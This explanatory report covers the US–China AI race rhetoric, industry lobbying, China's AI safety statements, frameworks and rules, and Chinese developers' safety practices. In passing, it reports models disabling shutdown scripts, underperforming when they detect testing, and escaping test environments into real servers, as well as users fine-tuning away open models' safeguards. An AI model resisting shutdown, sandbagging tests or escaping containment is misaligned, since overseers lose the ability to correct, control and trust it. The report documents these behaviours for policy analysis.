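*When the Chips are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces much of this history. It examines how technology companies and investors shaped the idea of an AI race. Lu is a journalist, and Hashim edits Transformer, which published Lu's article drawing on the paper. The article lists public statements by date, along with what each speaker wanted from the government and stood to gain. The statements come from testimony, essays, advertisements and companies' submissions to officials. The evidence of the speakers' interests comes from contracts, investments, donations, government appointments and some earlier press reports.

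This method can show who used the argument, when, and in support of what. It is less useful for measuring how common the argument was, which would require counting all the industry's lobbying, including lobbying that never mentions China. It also can't settle motive. Someone who sincerely fears Chinese power might start a defense company because of that fear, and would then also have a financial interest in making the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power to beat China, then launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. The essay may have been a sales pitch, or Aschenbrenner may have believed every word of it. Lu accepts that some of the people described in the article are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

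A better sign that interest shapes the argument is that companies use rivalry with China to support the policies that suit their business. Nvidia sells chips and says America wins by exporting them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and wants tighter controls on the chips they use. Even this shows only that interest influences which conclusions people draw. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown is a partial exception, since slower development would cost Anthropic money.

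The critics have ties of their own. Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organizations that Lu says shaped Biden's China policy. Lu discloses this funding, which gives Transformer no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### The paid influencers

Some of the lobbying was aimed directly at the public. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China. That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

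In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported for WIRED that a related nonprofit, Build American AI, was paying social media influencers. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* describes an Instagram video in which Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers, called for investment in "American-made AI". Strahle labeled the video an advertisement but did not say who paid for it. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged influencers to warn that Chinese AI could endanger American jobs, private data and national security.

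The report looks sound, but it has fewer independent sources than the coverage suggests. IBTimes UK was summarizing WIRED, and so was *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), a June article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online that used the story as proof that Washington "hypes" a Chinese threat. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* added separate support in November. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote a series of articles, most of them friendly to the AI industry. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. But some of the articles defended selling chips to China, so paid influencers were promoting both sides of the argument.

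None of this reporting measures whether the videos changed anyone's mind. The videos can't have created American distrust of China on AI, because pollsters found it in 2024, two years before Strahle's video. The industry's political money also didn't always go toward warnings about China. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

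People in China have run hidden campaigns too. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the company banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a network of Chinese origin that secretly campaigned against new American data centers. OpenAI wants those data centers built, so it has an interest in the finding, but it also had access to the accounts.

### Ahead, hostile or careless

People who bring up China in AI debates may be arguing that it is ahead or soon will be, that it is hostile, or that it is careless about safety. The table shows which of these arguments each statement quoted in this section makes. A dash means that the quoted words don't make the argument, though the speaker may have made it elsewhere.

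| Speaker | Ahead, or soon to be | Hostile | Careless about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | Yes | – | – |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Yes | In part | In part, on privacy |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Yes | – | – |
| Karp | – | Yes | – |
| Andreessen | Yes | Yes | – |
| Campaign against SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | – | – |
| Sacks, January 2025 | Yes | – | In part |
| Cruz and Cantwell, May 2025 | Yes | – | – |

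No one in the table says outright that China's government ignores the dangers of AI. Sacks comes closest, by doubting that China would restrain its own companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that policymakers in Washington hear there is little discussion of risk in China and little intention to regulate. They also report that companies warn of disaster from unsafe Chinese AGI. More often, people assume the claim without stating it. For example, a warning that safety tests in California would let China take the lead makes sense only if the tests are very expensive or China won't require similar ones.

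The three arguments need different evidence and support different policies. The claim that "China is ahead" is wrong in 2026. Brookings reports that American models "maintain a clear lead in overall performance" and that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. The claim that "China will soon be ahead" is a forecast, and the commission's version runs until 2031.

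A hostile government may still be careful with AI, because a government that wants power from AI also needs to control it. If China is careless, faster American development does not make Chinese laboratories safer unless the United States uses its lead to stop them or bargain with them.

### The case that they were right to worry

The most serious version of the worry begins with AI systems that can do AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress speeds up, and whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its systems to develop cyberattacks, drone swarms and missile defenses good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. It can then disarm everyone else with little loss to itself and keep its position indefinitely.

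Aschenbrenner thought that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive". On this view, evidence that China isn't racing today is little comfort. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI later and then become a formidable adversary, so a country that waited for proof might act too late. Some of these premises look stronger now than when Aschenbrenner wrote. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the work of coding agents may already show the early stages of AI speeding up its own development.

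Amodei made a similar case, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that democracies develop AI quickly together, keep key chips from their rivals, and then offer those rivals a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. In both cases, the fear is what a one-party state would do with AI that works as intended.

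National security writers rely more on what China has already done. President Xi told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes testimony that Chinese actors steal trade secrets and query American models in bulk to copy their abilities, and that the results help China's military. It also relays the witness's claim that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He takes this as a reason for vigilance because, in his view, the advantage will last only if American policy protects it. The historian Niall Ferguson, who does not favor racing, describes two "barely controlled" races in *Artificial Intelligence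 and Global Security* (2026), one among companies and one between the superpowers, and sees little sign of an agreement to limit either.

This is a strong argument for protecting American laboratories from spies and perhaps for restricting chip sales, but a much weaker one against safety rules. Amadori and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the winner can keep control of what it builds. If that is wrong, the country that wins the race loses control first, and rules that reduce the danger are worth giving up some of the lead for.

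### Why the critics still want it tested

A company that profits from a claim may still be right, so after discussing the speakers' interests, Lu separately examines whether China is doing what they say. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that it is "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely. Amadori and colleagues quote this passage. For Ó hÉigeartaigh, the fiction is that the United States and China are already racing each other toward that point.

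The claim that China is prioritizing AGI can be checked against Chinese plans, budgets and rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think this evidence counts against it, because China's leaders have put using AI across the economy ahead of reaching AGI. Aschenbrenner could agree that this is true now and still expect it to change. The two sides disagree most about what China would do later, which documents from 2025 can only partly settle.

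Talk of a race may also help bring one about. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that such rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, though it accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but if it describes a common reaction, American warnings about China could make Chinese policy less cautious, which would then seem to confirm the warnings.

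## What China's government has said and ruled about AI danger

Chinese officials have described AI that escapes human control as a danger since at least 2023, in increasing detail. The rules that bind Chinese companies mostly address other issues, chiefly the content AI services provide to the public. This record is strong evidence that Beijing sees the danger, but weaker evidence that it acts on it.

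### How a concern becomes a rule

Chinese policy often starts with a concern mentioned, usually without details, in a speech by Xi Jinping or a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Ministries and the research bodies under them work out what it means and write plans and frameworks. Standards committees turn these into tests and thresholds, regulators issue binding rules that rely on the standards, and officials and courts enforce the rules. Experts also pass ideas up to the leaders and supply many of their phrases. Some concerns never get past the first stage.

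| Stage | Legal force | Examples concerning AI danger |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches, declarations and Party documents | None for companies, though officials take direction from Party decisions | Bletchley Declaration (2023), Third Plenum decision (2024), Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026), Qiushi essay (November 2026) |
| Institutions and plans | None for companies | China AI Safety and Development Association (2025), announcement of faster AI legislation (November 2026) |
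| Frameworks and voluntary standards | Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 (2024–2026) |
| Binding rules | Companies must comply | Rules on generative AI services (2023) and on labelling AI content (2025) |
| Enforcement | Refusal of registration, penalties, damages | Registration reviews, court cases |

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for systems of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" to keep AI under human control (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). A week later, a commentator on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, repeated the sentence almost word for word. A standards committee copied it into the principles of its new safety framework in September, and Qiushi itself printed it in November. In these first stages, officials can take the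 repetition as a sign that the subject is safe to work on, but companies are not yet required to do anything.

China can move quickly from guidance to technical standards. Four months after the first safety framework came out in September 2024, the committee behind it published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States, whose standards agency published a comparable voluntary framework.

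### Declarations and speeches

In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

Zhang's remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on superintelligence. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so the memo can't show how typical they are. Almost all the official statements in it come from international settings, such as the UN, the World Economic Forum in Davos and China's own World AI Conference, which makes them weak evidence of what the government thinks.

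The Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of the Central Committee that set policy for the next five years, is better evidence, although it produced only one clause on the subject. In its decision, the committee told the Party's own officials to establish a system for supervising AI *anquan* (safety or security). The clause came in a passage on public safety, after others on disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity. This placement suggests that the drafters were thinking of physical harm to the public and not only ideology, but the decision did not specify which dangers of AI it meant or who should supervise them.

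A few later documents were more specific. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and weapons uses) "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* that this appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that risk. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that Beijing may simply have wanted to advertise a workshop on chemicals it had recently co-hosted.

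The subject reached the highest level in July 2026, when Xi called in a speech to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It is uncertain how far the speech settled the leadership's view of AI safety. Before it, a specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the leadership's agenda but that the leaders "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

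### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of what could go wrong with AI. It is published by TC260, a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and a new version has come out every September since 2024. According to Sheehan and Singer, contributors to the second version included leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, along with the technical organizations closest to the government.

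The framework is guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, told state television that regulators could use it as "a ruler" to measure a company. Hangzhou Net's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) carried the interview.

The three versions treat the dangers that matter most here quite differently.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and attacks | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI; developers should keep such material out of training data | Attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons; AI agents could start cyberattacks unprompted |
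| Open-weight models | Flaws in one model can pass to models built on it | Criminals could more easily train malicious models | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Loss of control | A future possibility: AI that copies itself and seeks power over people | People keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Models already resist shutdown and deceive testers; AI's self-improvement may outrun human control |

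The second version of the framework took the largest step on weapons. Sheehan and Singer call its passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably take in information with military uses during training. TC260 proposed excluding sensitive data in those fields from training. This is a real technical measure, but it does little about a model that can work out the missing steps or look them up online. The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), adds much more about computer attacks. It warns that an attacker can now launch a complex attack by giving orders in ordinary language, and that defenses built on fixed rules may fail structurally.

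Open-weight models are an awkward subject for Chinese regulators because Chinese companies release so many of them and the government has generally supported this. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 version was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, but they found its remedy "unsatisfying" because it amounted to a sentence calling for stronger assessment of flaws that spread from the models. In 2026 TC260 described the central problem, which is that someone who downloads an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and the developer can't fix all the copies. TC260 also criticized closed models in the same paragraph because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

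TC260's treatment of loss of control changed most. In 2024 the committee described it as something that might happen one day, in language close to science fiction. In 2025 it moved the subject to the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI, and the law professor Hong Yanqing wrote in an accompanying explainer that the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". By 2026 the committee was citing industry reports that some models had already altered or disabled their shutdown scripts, that some had deliberately done worse on tests once they detected they were being tested, and that some had broken out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. It also wrote that AI was showing a "self-accelerating" trend of improving itself, and called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this trend would exceed human control.

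American safety researchers worry about the same behaviors. A committee that cared only about censorship would have little reason to write about shutdown scripts. The first test set for the belief was whether officials describe loss of control in specific terms in a text meant for their own bureaucracy, and they do so here.

But the same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It calls for tolerance toward new research and uses, with trial zones where companies can make mistakes under supervision. It commits TC260 only to "actively study" common norms for catastrophic risk. It also lists American-style export controls as a supply-chain risk, among the dangers to AI *anquan*, which here clearly means "security".

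### What companies must do by law

The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public in mainland China a service able to influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This exemption makes sense for a rule about public speech, but it leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before a system is released.

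A TC260 standard sets out what the company has to test. The version of 2024 lists the 31 risks mentioned earlier in connection with China Media Project's study of its successor. They fall into five groups:

- eight concern political and public order, including subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, terrorism and pornography;
- nine concern discrimination;
- five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets;
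- seven concern the rights of individuals, including health, reputation and privacy;
- two concern accuracy and reliability in specialized uses such as medicine.

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, which deal with the political and discrimination risks, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone design a pathogen or escaping its operators' control. The ban on promoting terrorism might cover some requests for weapons instructions, but it governs a model's answers and does not measure its abilities.

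About a quarter of the listed risks are political, the refusal tests focus even more on political content, and no test is specific to catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer reach a similar conclusion about Chinese regulation in general, writing that control of politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

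Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others go in the file's metadata, which platforms must check. The labels help against fraud and fabricated news but do nothing about the more extreme dangers. They also show that China can take a concern from framework to binding rule in about a year.

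Other parts of the law have changed more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI that commits the state to improving risk monitoring and supervision but puts no new duties on developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treated the clause as a sign of continued attention to the subject. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability, which Yablonskaya (2026) describes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault, but the court expects more care from the maker the more autonomously a system acts. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a body. The opinion gives companies some financial reason to control their agents, though a court can award damages only after the harm.

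China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. If the standards cover the whole life cycle, they would apply to models in training, closing a gap in the 2023 measures. This is still a plan, and how much it counts as evidence depends on what the legislature passes.

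Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, argued in an academic journal that the State Council should have a legal "safety valve", the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular AI systems that threaten human survival, under strict conditions. According to Concordia AI, Zhou conceded that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general AI law is needed. A law with such a clause would be hard to explain as a censorship tool, because the state can already ban content it dislikes.

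Enforcement is the least visible stage. Registration gives the regulator power over releases, but the regulator has so far built few tests for dangers other than those in a model's output. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's own technical center, said on state television in September 2026 that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails (China National Radio, *What Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework Focuses On*, 2026). His admission is useful evidence because he has every reason to praise the system.

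### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay under the name Qing Yuan. Most of it covers familiar subjects, including deepfakes, autonomous weapons, attacks on cities' water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. In a sentence that drew attention abroad, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that the result could even threaten human survival.

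According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi belongs to the Central Committee, and officials read it to learn what the Party thinks. Jacquesthibs cautions that the Qiushi essay may express the journal's own view and not a change of policy, that it does not call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

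The sentence was deliberate. Eleven days later the journal's website ran a shorter article, Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which reprinted the essay's account of the dangers, including the warning about human survival, and left out most of the rest. Earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The same site then published a commentary by Zhong Yan, *Who Takes the Blame for AI That Might Get Out of Control?* (2026), which opened with the words "What humanity has long feared has finally happened." Zhong described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips, gave both sides of the scientific debate, and concluded that a growing number of people see loss of control as a real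 risk. Zhong also used the incident to criticize the United States for paying too little attention to safety, and insisted that China must on no account refuse to develop AI.

The Qiushi essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants AI kept under human control, with red lines, but also wants every country to choose its own way of regulating and industry to have room to experiment. Because rivalry makes agreement difficult, Qing Yuan proposes beginning with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who thought human extinction was close would be unlikely to start with these. The essay suggests that the Party now permits its members to discuss this danger and takes it seriously as a possibility, but not that the leadership has made it a priority.

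### "Fearmongering"

Two months before the essay, Chinese officials had given a very different impression. The Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Anyone who heard only this reply could reasonably conclude that the Chinese government thinks Americans invented the danger.

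The events of that September make this unlikely. On September 10 the website of a state newspaper ran a Global Times report about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report is translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. On September 12 Amodei called for a slowdown and tighter export controls, and Global Times condemned his proposal. On September 14 TC260, a government committee, published its own warning about AI that improves itself beyond human control.

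The simplest explanation is that Beijing objected to who was proposing the slowdown and on what terms. The newspaper reports prove less than they seem to, however, because editors can print an alarming claim by foreigners without believing it. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful technology that they can govern. Officials with that view would write long lists of risks and countermeasures but consider talk of extinction exaggerated, which roughly matches the record. They may be overconfident rather than indifferent, but that could do as much damage.

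### The sceptical reading

Sceptics argue that these documents are written for foreign readers, that the state has no body able to act on the warnings, and that "security" in them means the Party's own security.

The first point has a good deal of support. A China specialist told Axios, for *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), that Beijing had used its AI talks with the Biden administration mainly "to gather information about the United States" and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in France, as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. That June, the Carnegie Endowment found that the association's primary function was to represent China internationally. It may lose even that role, which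 Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, expected a new world AI organization based in China to take over.

Sceptics are probably right about the declarations and the association, but probably wrong to think the safety framework was written only to impress foreigners. TC260 did publish each version in English as well as Chinese, and the introduction to its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists consensus among governments and international organizations as an aim. But Sheehan and Singer point out that the regulator released the second version at its annual cybersecurity week, "a thoroughly domestic event", when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The committee released the third version at the opening of the same annual event, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released*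 (2026). Sheehan and Singer also stress that the first version had already led to Chinese standards. A document meant only for foreigners would not need to set tasks for Chinese standards writers.

The second point, that no state body tests frontier models for the worst dangers, is partly right, but Chinese state bodies do test models for some dangerous abilities. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It published the results, though they reflect poorly on China's best-known developers. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one controllable. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.

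But companies could release the models anyway. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a program for which companies are "invited to register", so the program is closer to a certificate than a license. CAICT's priorities also support the sceptics. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. CAICT also noted that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values.

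Some of this has since changed. A new group on AI safety first met in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency center, a police research institute and a state security-testing center. Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. According to a September headline in the same publication, the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. An official researcher said, in the report carried by China National Radio, that China had built an assessment system combining companies' own tests, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The people and organizations needed for serious testing are coming together, but the weakest part of China's record, as sceptics rightly emphasize, is that no rule yet makes a release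 depend on tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

The third point is that Beijing fears for the Party, not for humanity. The binding rules and the history of the word *anquan* support this. The documents on loss of control fit it less well, because even a government that cares only about power has reason to fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control.

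A selfish motive would give the Party good reason to insist on shutdown switches and tests for deception, but much less reason to let foreigners check them. The sceptics' argument is most persuasive on this point. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the dangers will eventually require cooperation, rates China's willingness to make and keep firm international commitments on AI safety as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. The frameworks and registration rules are consistent with that judgment, since they all leave the Chinese state to supervise itself.

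## What Chinese AI developers do about safety

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to test their AI models for safety. For most of the next two years, China's leading developers published almost no test results. Between October and early December 2026, six of them changed how they train, test or release their strongest models, although no known Chinese rule required them to. These changes count against the idea that Chinese developers don't care about AI danger, but outsiders can check few of them.

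### The 2024 commitments

The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu (Z.AI) and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. They proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

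China Media Project objects that the companies probably meant something different by "safety". Ten of the 17 helped draft the official standard that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its 31 risks. Work on it had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed. The standard also calls for red-teaming, and one set of sample questions tests whether a model recognizes that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

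China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave a stock answer that named no programs. Alibaba's model recommended some and praised the government's own work.

This is a good reason not to assume that the pledge's English phrase "AI safety and security" means what it would in an American company's pledge. But it doesn't show that the signatories meant only politics, since a company can test a model for both dissent and weapons knowledge. It is also hard to tell whether they kept the promise, because the best public evidence covers only what companies published, and they may have run tests they didn't publish.

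### How few results they published

That evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. At least five of the nine had signed the commitments, directly or through a subsidiary. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main findings:

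- 31 models (3.6 percent) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to that particular model;
- nine of those (1.1 percent of the total) had one at or before launch;
- 813 models (95 percent) had no safety disclosure that the researchers could find.

The other 13 presumably had some disclosure, but no result for the specific model. A single test result was enough for a model to count toward the 3.6 percent, although some accounts describe that figure as the share of models with a published safety report. The share with a full safety report, meaning a developer's published account of a model's risks and tests, is probably lower.

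The count can also make Chinese companies look more careless than they are. Nine companies averaged about 95 models each, so the total must include many that were far from the frontier. A developer that carefully tested its best model every year and published nothing on the rest would score badly. Companies may also have tested in private, and they had to do some testing to register public services with the regulator, though mostly for political content. A single figure for more than five years cannot show a trend, and the count stopped just before practice began to change.

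A fair comparison with American companies would require counting their models the same way, including small ones. The nearest evidence is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. These frameworks describe what a company plans to do about dangerous models, not how its models performed in tests. The index also found that some American frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. American companies disclose more about their plans than Chinese companies do, but outsiders often can't hold them to those plans either.

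The result came after launch for 22 of the 31 Chinese models that have one. That delay matters most when people can already download the model.

### Why a company can't recall an open model

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese labs hurried to build competitors, and many started from Meta's open-weight model Llama. Open-weight models soon took "center stage" in China, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

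The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers. It can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban a user and repair a flaw for everyone at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain how the developer loses these powers when it releases the weights:

- Users run their own copies, so the developer can't see what they do with them.
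- Users can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. One person who does this can pass the altered copy to everyone else.
- Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the refusals by accident.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should hold back an open model at a lower level of danger than a closed one, because they can't rely on safeguards once an open model is released.

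Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote the framework together. Zhipu releases open-weight models and so has an interest in defending them, but the framework's case for openness is reasonable. Outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws and check its developer's claims, some safety research requires the weights, and people defending a network from attack can run the model on their own machines. Running and altering the largest models also takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

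They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That omission is questionable. If a closed model began to resist its operators, its developer could at least shut down the servers running it, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open model.

Developers of open models have two main ways to reduce misuse. They can keep a dangerous ability out of the model during training, or they can withhold some or all of the weights. Chinese companies began doing both in autumn 2026.

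### What six companies changed

The Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists changes at five companies. The Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) adds a sixth company, MiniMax.

| Company and model | What it changed | Outside testing reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hy4 | Filtered hacking material out of training, published an 81-page safety report, released the weights 16 days after launch | Yes, of frontier risks |
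| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Commissioned a test of loss of control, later adopted a risk policy | Yes, of loss of control |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking abilities | No |
| Zhipu, GLM 5.3 | Held security reviews, then released the weights in stages | No |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | Added safeguards and kept a more powerful version closed | No |
| MiniMax, M4 | Withheld some abilities from the public version | No |

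**Tencent** changed its release practice the most. It released the weights for a preview of Hy4 when it announced the preview in August (Tencent, 2026). It launched the finished model on November 4 but held back the weights, promising to release them with safety documents focused on cybersecurity and biology. Tencent released the weights on November 20 under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model commercially, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

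Tencent had also removed material on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). This protects an open model better than trained refusals do, because a user who removes the refusals gets a model that knows less about these subjects. But someone with the right texts can teach the model what it missed, and Tencent published resources for fine-tuning along with the weights. The filtering probably also made the model less useful to security professionals, who use penetration testing to find weaknesses in their clients' networks and may now prefer another model.

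The safety report made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent evaluations of frontier risks, according to Thorbecke. The column doesn't identify the evaluators or give Hy4's results. The report's 81 pages show effort but don't establish that the model is safe.

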